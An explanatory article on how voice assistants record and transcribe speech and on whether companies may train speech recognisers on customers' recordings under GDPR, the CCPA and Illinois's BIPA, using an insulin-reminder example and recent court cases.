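# Training speech recognition on voice assistant recordings under GDPR and CCPA

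## How voice assistants record speech and learn from it

Voice assistants, such as Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant, are software that carries out spoken commands. They run on phones, watches, cars and smart speakers, and they depend on a speech recogniser, a model that turns recorded speech into text. Companies train the recogniser on large numbers of recordings, preferably of their own customers giving real commands in everyday surroundings. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) govern much of what companies may do with these recordings. How either law applies depends on what a device records, when the audio leaves the device and what the company does with the audio afterwards.

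### From standby to answer

A voice assistant's microphone stays on during standby. The device keeps the last few seconds of sound in a buffer, a small section of memory where new audio continually overwrites old, and checks it for the wake word, the phrase that opens a command. No audio leaves the device at this stage, according to *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body through which Europe's privacy regulators issue common guidance. Amazon (2018) told two US senators that its Echo speakers hold the buffer only in temporary memory.

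The wake-word detector has to be small because it runs constantly. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy? (2020)*, a study of accidental activations, examined the model that detects "Computer" on one Echo. The model took up less than 2 MB and used about half of the processor's time.

Apple set out the calculation behind its "Hey Siri" detector in 2017. The microphone delivers 16,000 measurements a second. Software turns these into frames, each describing the sound spectrum over about a hundredth of a second, and feeds some twenty frames at a time to a neural network. The network returns probabilities for about twenty classes of sound: those that make up "Hey Siri", plus silence and other speech. A further step checks whether the right sounds arrive in the right order, by keeping a running score for each position *i* in the phrase at each moment *t*:

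F(i, t) = max{ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) } + q(i, t)

Here q(i, t) is the network's log score for sound *i* at that moment. The first option in the braces applies if the speaker is still on sound *i*, and the second applies if the speaker has just reached it from the previous sound. The terms s and m are penalties for staying and for moving on, which Apple calculated from how long each sound lasts in its training data. The score at the last position is the detector's confidence that someone has said the whole phrase, and Siri activates if that score passes a threshold.

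A threshold on a confidence score will sometimes give the wrong answer. A higher threshold makes the device ignore more people who are talking to it, while a lower one produces more false wakes, which are activations when nobody said the wake word or meant to address the device. Engineers measure the two errors in different units. *A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices* (2017) reports false alarms per hour over 924 hours of television noise, and misses as a share of 65,581 recordings of people saying the keyword. No formula converts one measure into the other, so choosing a threshold is partly a judgement about which error customers will tolerate. An Alexa device makes about 2.4 million wake-or-not decisions a month, by the figures in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026),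 so even one error in a million means an occasional false wake.

Designers reduce the trade-off by adding a second detector. A lenient model that needs little computation runs all the time, and a stronger one examines only the audio that the first lets through. In *Robust Wake-up Word Detection by Two-stage Multi-resolution Ensembles*, López, Luque and colleagues (2023) report that the always-on stage of their design takes 144,400 operations. Running their stronger model continuously would take 456.6 million, more than 3,000 times as many.

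Where the second check runs matters a lot for privacy. Very often it runs on the company's servers. The EDPB notes that developers then tend to set the local threshold fairly low, so that almost every genuine command gets through, and leave the server to reject the mistakes. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting (2021)*, a survey of the field, reports that Google's server check cut false alarms drastically while missing only slightly more real commands. But the device streams the supposed wake word and the speech after it together, as the survey also points out, so the server already has the audio by the time it rejects a false wake. In the design Apple described for iOS 17, by contrast, all the checks run on the device if its hardware is recent enough. One of them compares the voice with the owner's, and another examines the full utterance for signs that the speaker was not addressing Siri.

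The audio that an Echo sends to the server begins slightly before the wake word. Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, written for manufacturers that build Alexa into their own products, specifies 500 milliseconds of earlier audio, which helps the system gauge the background noise. The wake word and the command follow in ten-millisecond pieces until the server determines that the speaker has finished. If the server cannot confirm the wake word, it discards the utterance.

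The speech recogniser transcribes the command if it can. Language-understanding software then extracts an intent (the action requested) and its slots (details such as a time or a place). If a third-party app handles the request, it receives the intent and slots, but usually not the recording. The assistant carries out the action or finds an answer, synthesises a spoken reply and returns to standby. The return to standby can now come later than it used to. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, joining Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, turns on a mode that lets customers make follow-up requests without repeating the wake word.

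### What the recogniser learns from

Training a recogniser means giving it a recording, comparing its output with the correct transcript, and adjusting the model's parameters so that the correct words become slightly more probable. This process repeats over a very large number of examples. Most training happens on servers that hold the recordings, but in federated learning, devices train on their own data and send back only changes to the model.

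Adjusting the model requires a correct transcript as well as the audio. Suppose a recogniser mishears "insulin" as "insulation". If the company trains the model on that transcript as though it were correct, the model becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. To prevent this, people listen to some recordings and correct the transcripts. The EDPB gives the example of a user who has to say a command three times before the assistant understands. The company sends all three recordings to reviewers, who correct the transcripts, and then adds the results to its training data. Amazon describes a reviewer noticing that Alexa had mistaken a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston. People don't have to correct every clip, however. For the first "Hey Siri" detector, Apple transcribed its training phrases automatically, and staff checked a subset.

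The usual measure of a recogniser is its word error rate (WER). It compares the machine's transcript with what the person actually said:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words (substitutions), D the number of missing words (deletions), I the number of added words (insertions), and N the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "remind me to take my insulin at eight tomorrow morning", which is ten words, and the recogniser returns "remind me to take insulation at eight yes tomorrow morning". It dropped "my", replaced "insulin" with "insulation", and inserted a "yes" spoken by somebody else in the room. Three errors in ten words give a WER of 30%. WER counts every word equally, so dropping "my" raises it as much as replacing "insulin" does, although only the second error spoils the reminder.

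Companies want customers' recordings because speech at home differs from the speech of hired speakers in a studio. Studio speech is close to the microphone, free of echo and usually read aloud. A command from across a kitchen reaches the device faintly, mixed with echoes and other noise. The difference is large enough that Amazon offers device makers three recognition profiles, for close, near and distant speech. In its 2018 letter to the senators, Amazon added that acoustics vary between homes and within them, and that customers vary widely in accent and vocabulary. A model trained on few speakers with a given accent will tend to recognize their speech less accurately, so the composition of the training data matters as well as its size.

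In its letter, Amazon calls training on real interactions necessary, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion and doesn't quantify the gain. Apple gives a more concrete account. It first tested "Hey Siri" on recordings of people who happened to say the phrase while pressing the button on their phones. Those speakers were within arm's reach of the microphone, so the recordings were a poor guide to how well the detector would work across a room. Apple then made recordings in kitchens, cars, bedrooms and restaurants, with native speakers of each language, at what it describes as considerable expense. Staged recordings can evidently supply some of the missing conditions, which complicates Amazon's claim. It is harder to stage the full range of accents and rooms, or to guess what people will ask for.

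Apple also found that customers' recordings from a device that records only after waking miss the times it should have woken but did not. The recordings are still useful for measurement. Every week, Apple sampled recordings from ordinary use to estimate how often Siri woke by mistake.

### The two laws

GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018 to organisations established in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An American company that sells smart speakers in Germany must therefore comply. The law governs personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. National authorities enforce it, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The largest fine of the law's first seven years was the €1.2 billion that Ireland's authority imposed on Meta in May 2023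 for transferring Facebook users' data to the United States. Parts of the text may change, as EU governments settled their negotiating position on amendments in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data.

Under GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and it has most of the legal duties. An organisation can be the controller for one use of data but not for another. In an example from the EDPB, a bank offers its customers a voice app and is the controller for that service, while the assistant's maker only processes data on the bank's behalf. If the maker then uses the same data to improve its own speech recogniser, it becomes the controller for that use. A controller may use personal data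 only if it has one of the six legal grounds in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests, which requires weighing the organisation's need against the effect on the people concerned.

The CCPA, which protects California residents, took effect on 1 January 2020, and amendments that voters approved later that year took effect in 2023. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* say it applies to for-profit companies that do business in the state and meet any one of three tests: annual revenue of at least $26.625 million; buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more residents or households; or earning half their revenue from selling or sharing it. The agency and the state's Attorney General enforce the law, and individuals can sue only over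 certain data breaches. Orrick (2024), a law firm, gives the maximum fine per violation from January 2025 as $2,663, or $7,988 for the most serious categories, such as violations involving children's information. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) announced a $12.75 million penalty against General Motors for selling drivers' location and driving data, which was then the largest CCPA penalty and roughly a hundredth of Meta's fine.

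Under GDPR, a company needs a legal ground before it uses personal data. The CCPA instead mostly lets a company use what it collects, but gives people the right to find out about that use and to have their information corrected or deleted. They can refuse only the sale of their information, its sharing for targeted advertising, and some uses of sensitive information. Since 2023, a company's purpose has also had to be one that consumers would reasonably expect, a disclosed purpose compatible with those expectations, or one they have agreed to, and the use must be necessary and proportionate to that purpose.

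### One reminder in Germany and one in California

Suppose one person in Germany and another in California each say the wake word to a smart speaker at home, followed by "remind me to take my insulin at eight". In both rooms, a guest is talking in the background.

Besides those eight words, the recording that reaches the server includes half a second of audio from before the wake word, when the guest may have been the only person speaking, and the guest's voice during the command. The user set up the device and accepted its terms, but the guest did neither. The command strongly suggests that the person who gave it has diabetes. The assistant transcribes the audio and uses the transcript to create a reminder with a text and a time.

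The EDPB separates four common purposes for which companies use such data. Applied to the insulin command, they are:

1. Carrying out the request: transcribing the command and setting the reminder.
2. Improving the model: adding the recording to the training data, perhaps after a reviewer has listened to it and corrected "insulation" to "insulin".
3. Identifying the speaker: comparing the voice with stored examples to work out which member of the household wants the reminder.
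4. Profiling: noting an apparent interest in diabetes, and using it to personalise content or choose advertisements.

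## What the law counts a voice recording as

After the insulin command, the assistant's maker may hold the recording, its transcript, a link from both to the user's account, a voiceprint (a numerical template of a voice, which can identify the speaker), and the numerical features that the recogniser computes from the audio. The company has to classify each of these five things before it can decide anything else about training, because some are subject to much stricter rules than others.

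The table gives the likely classification under GDPR, the CCPA and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a 2008 law that covers only a short list of bodily identifiers.

| Item | GDPR | CCPA | BIPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of the insulin command | Personal data, and health data because of the words | Personal information; arguably sensitive because of the words | Disputed if the company could identify the speaker from it |
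| Transcript | Same as the recording | Same as the recording | Outside the law |
| Account link | Personal data | Personal information | Outside the law, but evidence that the company can identify the speaker |
| Voiceprint | Biometric data; special category when used to identify someone | Biometric information; sensitive when used to identify someone | Covered |
| Numerical features | Personal data while anyone can reasonably link them to a person | Personal information on the same condition | Disputed in the Siri lawsuit |

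### Whether the data point to a person

Under Article 4(1) of GDPR, personal data includes information about people who can be identified only indirectly, for example through an account number or a location. Recital 26, part of the law's explanatory preamble, adds that a company must consider every means of identifying someone that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

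A recording stored under a customer's account easily meets this test. Replacing the account number with a random code doesn't change the result while the company keeps the key. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way of identifying anyone. That reasoning doesn't apply to the company that holds the key, and a recipient of audio might still be able to identify the speaker by voice.

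*AI voice transcription*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats a voice as personal data as a general rule, but adds that how far a voice alone identifies the speaker depends on the circumstances. People who know the speaker may recognise the voice, and so may anyone with a sample to compare it with. The guest in the German kitchen has no account with the company, but the guest's voice is probably personal data because the recording ties it to a particular home at a particular time.

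A transcript attributes words to someone even though it contains no voice. The follow-up guidance, the AEPD's *AI Voice Transcription (II)*, gives the example of a system that writes "Hitler" when the speaker said the surname "Schindler". The error is also personal data, and the speaker has a right to have it corrected. By the same logic, the user in Germany could ask the company to correct "insulation" to "insulin".

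A recogniser usually starts from numerical features of the audio, such as spectral frames like those in Apple's wake-word detector. A company that deletes the audio but keeps detailed frames gains little, because software can turn them back into intelligible speech. GDPR makes no exception for data in numerical form. The model updates that devices send back in federated learning are harder to classify. Whether they are also personal data depends on what someone could recover from them.

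### The words can make a recording health data

Article 9 of GDPR prohibits the use of special category data, such as data concerning health, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, unless an exception in the article applies. The EDPB says a voice assistant can handle such data when it manages a user's medical appointments or passes commands to another company's ovulation tracker.

"Remind me to take my insulin at eight" belongs in the same group. In *Lindenapotheke* (October 2024), the Court of Justice treated the details of customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might have been buying for somebody else. The insulin command is a clearer case because the speaker says whose medicine it is.

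A recording counts as health data under Article 9 of the GDPR if it reveals something about a person's health, such as diabetes, even when the company only wants it to train a speech recogniser. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023), the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. This is awkward for companies with large training sets, because a million household commands will certainly include some about illness, prayer or sex.

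Filtering out sensitive commands before training works worst on misheard commands, because a filter would normally search the transcripts. If the recogniser transcribed "insulin" as "insulation", a search for medical words would miss the recording. Misheard commands are also the most useful for training the recogniser.

### When a voice counts as biometric

The EDPB guidelines apply Article 9 to voice data only when a company uses the voice to identify someone or when the data are sensitive for another reason, such as their content. Article 9 therefore doesn't cover every voice recording, even though it lists biometric data and the guidelines describe voice data as "inherently biometric personal data".

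The two positions fit together because GDPR uses two tests. Under Article 4(14), data are biometric if they result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Article 9 covers only biometric data that a company uses "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", so data can meet the Article 4(14) definition without falling into a special category.

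Even so, "inherently biometric" is broader than the definition the EDPB cites for it, because a microphone recording has not gone through any technical processing aimed at the speaker's identity. Recital 51 similarly counts photographs as biometric data only when they are "processed through a specific technical means" that allows identification or authentication. The recital does not mention voices, but there is no obvious reason to treat recordings differently. The disagreement matters little for training, since a company that wants only the words stays outside the biometric part of Article 9 on either reading.

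Speaker identification falls inside it. When a household sets up this feature, each member says a few phrases, and a neural network converts them into a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Engineers train the network so that two recordings of one person produce similar lists, whatever the person says. For a later command, the system calculates a new list and compares it with the stored one, commonly with this formula:

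score = (e · x) / (|e| |x|)

Here e is the stored voiceprint, x is the list from the new command, and the vertical bars mean the length of each list treated as a vector. The closer the score is to 1, the more alike the voices are, and the system accepts a match if the score is above a chosen threshold.

The system has to do this calculation before it knows who is speaking, so it does it for the guest too. The EDPB concludes that the guest's voice therefore also undergoes biometric identification. It recommends that assistants compare voices only when a user asks for it, and create, store and match voiceprints only on the device. Identification requires the speaker's explicit consent, but there is more choice of legal ground for training on the words.

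### California's definitions

Section 1798.140 of the California Civil Code defines personal information under the CCPA as information that "identifies, relates to, describes, is reasonably capable of being associated with" a particular consumer or household, or that someone could reasonably link to one. The statute lists "audio, electronic, visual, thermal, olfactory, or similar information" among its examples, so a plain recording qualifies. Because the definition includes households, recordings from a shared speaker can be personal information even if the company can't tell which member of the family spoke.

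It is less clear whether the recording is also biometric information. The definition covers bodily and behavioural characteristics that a business uses, or intends to use, "to establish individual identity". But its examples include "voice recordings, from which an identifier template" such as a voiceprint can be extracted, which describes almost any clear recording of speech. The history of the text supports the narrower reading, which depends on how the business uses or intends to use the recording. The original 2018 version covered characteristics that "can be used" to establish identity, and in 2020 voters approved amendments that changed this to "is used or is intended to be used". A company that trains only on the words therefore has a good argument that its recordings are not biometric information.

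A company can plausibly argue that containing a voice does not by itself make a recording sensitive under the CCPA. The relevant category of sensitive personal information is "the processing of biometric information for the purpose of uniquely identifying a consumer", which is close to the wording of Article 9 of the GDPR.

The content may still make a recording sensitive under CCPA. One sensitive category is personal information "collected and analyzed concerning a consumer's health". If the company notes an interest in diabetes and uses it to choose advertisements, the information plainly falls into this category. If it uses the insulin command only to correct a transcript, it could argue that it analysed the sounds and not the speaker's health. The company in Germany has no such argument under GDPR. Another CCPA category protects the content of people's letters, emails and texts, except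 those addressed to the business itself. This may well cover a text message dictated to an assistant.

Deidentified information is not personal information. Information qualifies only if nobody could reasonably use it to learn something about a particular consumer or connect it to that person in some other way. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, publicly commit not to reidentify anyone, and require recipients by contract to do the same. Removing the account link from a recording is unlikely to be enough, especially if the company holds voiceprints of its customers and could match the recording against them.

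### The voiceprint lawsuits in Illinois

BIPA covers biometric identifiers, defined as voiceprints, fingerprints, retina or iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting one, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. It must also have a public policy on keeping and destroying the data. People can sue without waiting for a regulator and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

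The statute does not define "voiceprint", as MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* points out. Two class actions against makers of voice assistants depend on what the word means.

One lawsuit concerns Alexa's Voice ID, an optional feature that recognises members of a household. Users enrol by saying several phrases into the Alexa app, and Amazon asks them on the enrolment screen to authorise the "creation, use, improvement, and storage" of their voice ID. The plaintiffs allege that Amazon never told them it was making a voiceprint or collecting biometric information, and that it profited from the data and disclosed it without consent. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois certified a class of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014. Amazon had admitted that about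 1.18 million users with Illinois billing addresses had enrolled.

Amazon argues that there is no evidence that Voice ID creates voiceprints, but it also commissioned a survey in which about 87% of participants understood from its disclosures that Voice ID did collect a biometric voiceprint. It offers the survey as evidence of informed consent. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois left both arguments for later, since certification decides only whether the users can sue together. Levine (2025), in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*, reports that a federal appeals court refused in March 2026 to hear Amazon's challenge to the certification. Mediation had failed in February, and the parties scheduled another attempt for 29 October.

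The Siri case could affect far more companies, because it does not depend on an optional feature. As Maatman, Ryan and Zmick describe the claim in *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class*, Siri recognises speech by automatically computing "feature vectors" from everything a user says, and these vectors could identify the speaker. If that is enough to make a voiceprint, then ordinary speech recognition collects biometric identifiers, and most recognisers on the market may do so too. A state judge in Cook County certified the class on 29 January 2026 but has not decided whether the vectors are voiceprints. Apple estimated that it had 2.6 to 3.9 million Siri users in Illinois, based on 20% to 30% of device owners turning Siri on.

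A related case against Meta gives some support to the Siri plaintiffs. An Illinois user sued over audio she sent through Facebook and Messenger, and Meta replied that it held only recordings and had never used them to identify her. In May 2026, Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, she held that "BIPA applies if it could" identify the speaker, even if it was never used to do so. She counted Meta's ability to connect recordings to accounts as relevant evidence and did not require formal enrolment. But she declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint, and Meta can still win at trial.

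This test is stricter than those in GDPR and the CCPA, whose special rules for biometrics apply when the purpose is to identify someone. Under it, a company's promise never to identify anyone from its training recordings would offer little protection. However, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed a separate voiceprint suit under California law because the plaintiff had authorised Meta's use of his voice data.

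Where the data are stored may also matter. In August 2026 the federal appeals court that covers Illinois upheld the dismissal of a biometric claim by owners of Samsung phones and tablets because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*.

Illinois limited BIPA damages in 2024 by counting repeated collection of the same identifier from one person, by the same method, as a single violation. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied the amendment to cases already pending (Inside Privacy, *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*). One violation for each of 1.18 million Alexa users would still come to $1.18 billion at the negligent rate and $5.9 billion at the higher rate, although judges can award less. The Siri case is in a state court, which does not have to follow a federal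 court's reading of Illinois law.

Other plaintiffs have begun to use BIPA against the training of voice models itself, including the narrators and journalists who sued in 2026.

### Whether altering the voice takes a recording outside the law

If the voice identifies the speaker, a company might disguise it before training. The AEPD says GDPR would not apply to a voice altered at source so that nobody can identify the speaker, provided the company also cuts the links to other identifying information. GDPR would still apply to the words and the accompanying technical data if they relate to a person. The EDPB is more cautious, calling voice recordings especially challenging to anonymise and telling companies to check that their method works before they rely on it.

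The simplest methods distort the sound. One shifts the resonances of the vocal tract, which differ between speakers, much as a voice changer does. More elaborate systems rebuild the speech in three steps:

1. Neural networks separate the recording into a stream of features for the speech sounds, a pitch curve, and a list of numbers that describes the speaker, similar to a voiceprint.
2. The system replaces the speaker's list with an artificial one, for example an average of many other people's.
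3. A synthesiser produces new audio from the speech sounds, the pitch curve and the artificial speaker.

Some traits of the original speaker can remain in the rhythm, pitch curve and pronunciation. Some systems therefore also replace each speech feature with the nearest entry in a small fixed set, which removes fine detail.

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research competition, tests such systems against an attacker who knows the method and has trained a speaker-identification model on speech altered by it. The usual measure is the equal error rate (EER), which is the model's error rate when its threshold for accepting a match is set so that it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the true speaker. An EER of 50% means the attacker is guessing, so a higher EER means better privacy.

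In the 2024 challenge, which used recordings of people reading audiobooks, the EER on unaltered speech was about 5%. Shifting the resonances left the EER at about 5%, so a trained attacker could still recognise speakers about as well as before, but it raised a standard recogniser's word error rate from about 2% to 10%. The most protective of the organisers' six reference systems, which used a fixed set of speech features, raised the EER to about 34% and the word error rate to about 4%.

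An EER of 34% is far from anonymity. Suppose an attacker compares one altered recording with samples from 1,000 people, one of whom is the speaker. The attacker's model would reject about 660 of them and have a 66% chance of keeping the speaker among the rest. A time, a rough location or a name in the command could then narrow the list further. Attackers also improve, and in a follow-up competition in 2025 the best attacks cut the EER of the systems they targeted by 25% to 44% compared with the organisers' own attack. A cut of that size would bring 34% down to between 19% and 26%.

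The word error rates come from a recogniser trained on ordinary speech, so they don't show how well one trained on altered speech would understand customers. There is reason to expect some loss, because a system that resynthesises speech in an artificial voice tends to smooth away the accents, echoes and background noise that make customers' recordings useful. It also leaves the words unchanged, so a request for an insulin reminder remains health data under GDPR as long as the company can connect it to an account.

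## Finding a legal ground for training under European law

Most recordings of customers are personal data and some are health data, so a company in the EU needs a legal ground to train on them. The ePrivacy Directive governs how the company gets audio from the customer's device, and GDPR governs what it does with the audio afterwards.

### Getting the audio off the device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get the user's consent before it stores information on a device or reads information already there. The company doesn't need consent if the only purpose of the storage or access is to transmit a communication over a network, or if it is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

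The EDPB applies the rule behind cookie banners to voice assistants as well, because phones, smart speakers and smart TVs count as the user's equipment and the assistant has to read voice data from them. The rule covers any information on a device, whether or not it is personal data, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Planet49* (October 2019), a case about cookies.

When someone asks a voice assistant for an insulin reminder, the company can send the recording to its server without asking for consent, because the server needs the audio to do so. Training a speech recogniser isn't necessary to set the reminder, so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects consent if the company reads data from the device for any purpose other than carrying out requests. The EDPB adds that companies must be able to attribute consent to a particular user, so companies should use unregistered people's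 speech only to carry out their requests.

Because the device-access rule comes from a directive, each country enforces its own version. Germany's version is section 25 of the TDDDG, a law on privacy in telecommunications and digital services. Under GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters usually leads a case, but this does not apply to the device-access rule. In December 2020 the French regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon €35 million over cookies under France's version of the rule, although Amazon has its European headquarters in Luxembourg.

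### Contract covers the reminder but not the training

Even after lawfully transferring a recording from the device, the assistant's maker needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of GDPR for each purpose. A registered user has a contract with the maker, which mainly requires the maker to carry out the user's requests. The EDPB accepts such a contract as the legal ground for every step of that work, from capturing the command to speaking the reply.

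The EDPB rejects contract as the legal ground for adding recordings to the training data or sending them to reviewers for correction, mainly because voice assistants "are already functional when they come out of the box". A customer signs up for the assistant as it exists, and the maker can fulfill the contract without improving it. Terms of service often mention improvements, but in the EDPB's view that doesn't make the training necessary for the contract. Accepting the terms doesn't count as GDPR consent to training either, because agreeing to a contract and consenting to a use of personal data are separate acts.

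In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that a company can rely on contract only if the processing is objectively indispensable to what it has promised the customer. An assistant's maker could challenge the out-of-the-box argument, because a recogniser that never learned new words would soon fail on the names of new songs. One that keeps transcribing "insulin" as "insulation" is also not working properly for this customer. But the maker could keep the vocabulary current with published text and fix "insulin" with recordings from paid speakers, so it would struggle to prove that it cannot deliver the service without this customer's recording.

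The EDPB does allow for machine learning that the service itself requires. A feature that adapts to one user's speech at that user's request might qualify, but a general model for all users would not.

### Whether the guidelines require consent

In paragraph 80 of its 2021 guidelines, which deals with training, the EDPB rejects contract as a legal ground and tells the company to find another in Article 6, without naming one. The paragraph does not require consent, although summaries of the guidelines, including many from law firms, often report that the EDPB requires it for training.

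The case for consent comes from paragraphs 26 to 29, on the device-access rule. A company that asks for consent to read the device must explain everything it will do with the data, so the EDPB reasons that the same consent will "generally" be the most suitable ground for the later use too. It also warns companies not to use Article 6 to weaken the device-access rule's protection. In paragraph 87, the EDPB more firmly calls for consent "in principle" when processing is not necessary for the contract, but that paragraph is about personalised content, not training.

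Elsewhere the guidelines imply that assistant makers may rely on legitimate interests for some purposes. Under paragraph 164, a company cannot use this ground to refuse a request for erasure, because users do not reasonably expect further processing of their data. That rule would be unnecessary if the ground were never available. But the reasoning behind it also weakens a company's case for using the ground at all, since users' expectations are an important part of the test for legitimate interests.

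### The case for legitimate interests

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, covers AI models in general. In it, the Board accepts that developers can rely on legitimate interests if they pass a three-step test that the Court of Justice developed in earlier cases.

A company must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly defined, and real and present. "Developing better AI" is too vague, but "reducing errors in German commands spoken from across a room" is probably specific enough. The interest may be commercial, as the Court confirmed in October 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors.

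The next step, necessity, is to determine whether the company could reach the same goal by less intrusive means and whether it is using more data than the goal requires. Apple's staged recordings in kitchens and cars show that alternatives exist, though they are expensive. To assess necessity properly, a company would train one recogniser on staged recordings and recordings from customers who had agreed, train another with the remaining customers' recordings added, and compare their word error rates on the same test set. If the difference is negligible, the company doesn't need the extra recordings.

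Finally, the company weighs its interest against the effect on the people in the recordings. Under the opinion, relevant factors include the kind of data, the setting in which the company collected it, the company's relationship with these people and what they could reasonably expect. Safeguards can change the result. They include removing names and account numbers, leaving a reasonable time between collection and training so that people can object, and letting people opt out without giving a reason.

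This last step is difficult for voice recordings because they come from people's homes, include intimate subjects and capture bystanders. The EDPB's 2021 guidelines also describe the purpose users expect narrowly, as processing their voice to understand and respond to the request. A prominent notice could change that expectation somewhat, but a sentence in a long privacy policy would not. The law firm Osborne Clarke observes that relying on this ground for AI development is often difficult in practice, even though several regulators accept that AI development is a legitimate interest.

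The EDPB lists ten responses to the draft of its 2021 guidelines, seven of them from companies or business associations, including the German digital industry's association, Bitkom, and the carmakers' association, ACEA. Two good objections apply to a consent-only reading. First, Article 6 does not rank its six grounds, so a regulator cannot treat legitimate interests as second-best merely because consent gives people more control. Second, customers who agree to training may differ from those who do not, for example in age or dialect, which would skew the training data.

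The first objection is correct about GDPR, but the device-access rule still applies. That rule recognises only consent and two narrow exceptions, and has no equivalent of legitimate interests. The second objection matters for accuracy, but a company can address it without using anyone's recordings against their wishes. It can compare the accents and ages of customers who consent with those of all its customers, then pay people from underrepresented groups to make recordings.

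### Whether legitimate interests can work for audio from a device

A company's best reply is that it reads the device only once, when it sends the audio to the server to set a reminder. The device-access rule allows this without consent. The training uses the copy already on the server and reads nothing more from the device. On this argument, only GDPR governs the training, and legitimate interests is available as a legal ground.

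European regulators have rejected similar reasoning. In a 2012 opinion on cookies, the EDPB's predecessor concluded that a cookie with several purposes is exempt from consent only if each purpose would qualify for an exception on its own. By the same logic, a company that collects commands partly to build a training set needs consent for that purpose, even though a single transmission serves both purposes. In its 2020 guidelines on connected vehicles, the EDPB similarly concluded that a company that obtained data from a device with consent or under an exception needs fresh consent or a specific law before using the data for another purpose.

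These opinions do not bind courts, and the Court of Justice has not decided the point for voice assistants. The regulators' reasoning is also hard to limit to voice recordings, because typing a post into an app also causes a device to send information. Yet in May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne let Meta train AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts on the basis of legitimate interests. The parties argued that case under GDPR and the EU's Digital Markets Act.

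A company that trains on voice assistant recordings is in a weaker position than Meta was. The users in the Cologne case had chosen to publish their posts, and Meta had given them notice and a way to object. A person who says "remind me to take my insulin at eight" chooses to send those words to the assistant, but not to make them public. The recordings can also include audio that nobody chose to send, such as the half-second before the wake word or a guest's conversation.

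Even if a company won this argument, Article 9 of GDPR would still apply, because legitimate interests is a ground under Article 6 and not an exception to the ban on using health data. The company would have to remove every command that reveals something sensitive, and misheard commands make that unreliable. Legitimate interests is therefore a poor ground for training on ordinary household recordings. It better suits speech that did not come from a customer's device, such as published broadcasts, provided the company can deal with any sensitive content.

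### Using old recordings for a new purpose

The purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of GDPR requires a company to collect data for specified, explicit purposes and not to use them later in a way incompatible with those purposes. This principle applies when a company wants to train on voice commands that it collected only to carry out requests. A company that plans to train from the beginning must declare training as a purpose and have a legal ground for it when it collects the recordings.

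For a purpose that the company adds later without consent, Article 6(4) lists what it must consider:

- how closely the new purpose relates to the original one
- the context of the collection, including the relationship between the company and the person
- the kind of data, especially whether they fall into a special category
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes

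Companies can point to *Digi* (October 2022), in which a Hungarian internet provider copied customers' details into a test database to fix a technical fault. The Court of Justice saw a specific link between correcting errors that could harm the service and performing the customers' contracts. But it held that the provider could not lawfully keep the database longer than the tests and corrections required.

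Correcting a recogniser's mistakes resembles correcting faults in a database, so the relationship between the two purposes favours the company, but the other factors mostly do not. Years of household speech reveal much more than a customer list, and training a general recogniser has no clear end date, unlike the repair of a single fault. The EDPB's connected-vehicles guidelines rule out the compatibility test altogether for data that a company obtained through the device-access rule. A company with an archive of old commands would do better to ask its customers for consent, and to delete the recordings of those who do not agree unless it has another valid reason to keep them.

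### What valid consent involves

Consent under GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or clear action. In *Planet49* the Court held that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. The device-access rule uses the same standard, so one well-designed request can satisfy both laws.

The EDPB expects users to have a separate choice for each purpose, so that they can, for example, let reviewers listen to their recordings but refuse voice identification. The default setting should store as little as possible, and a setup screen should give the options equal prominence.

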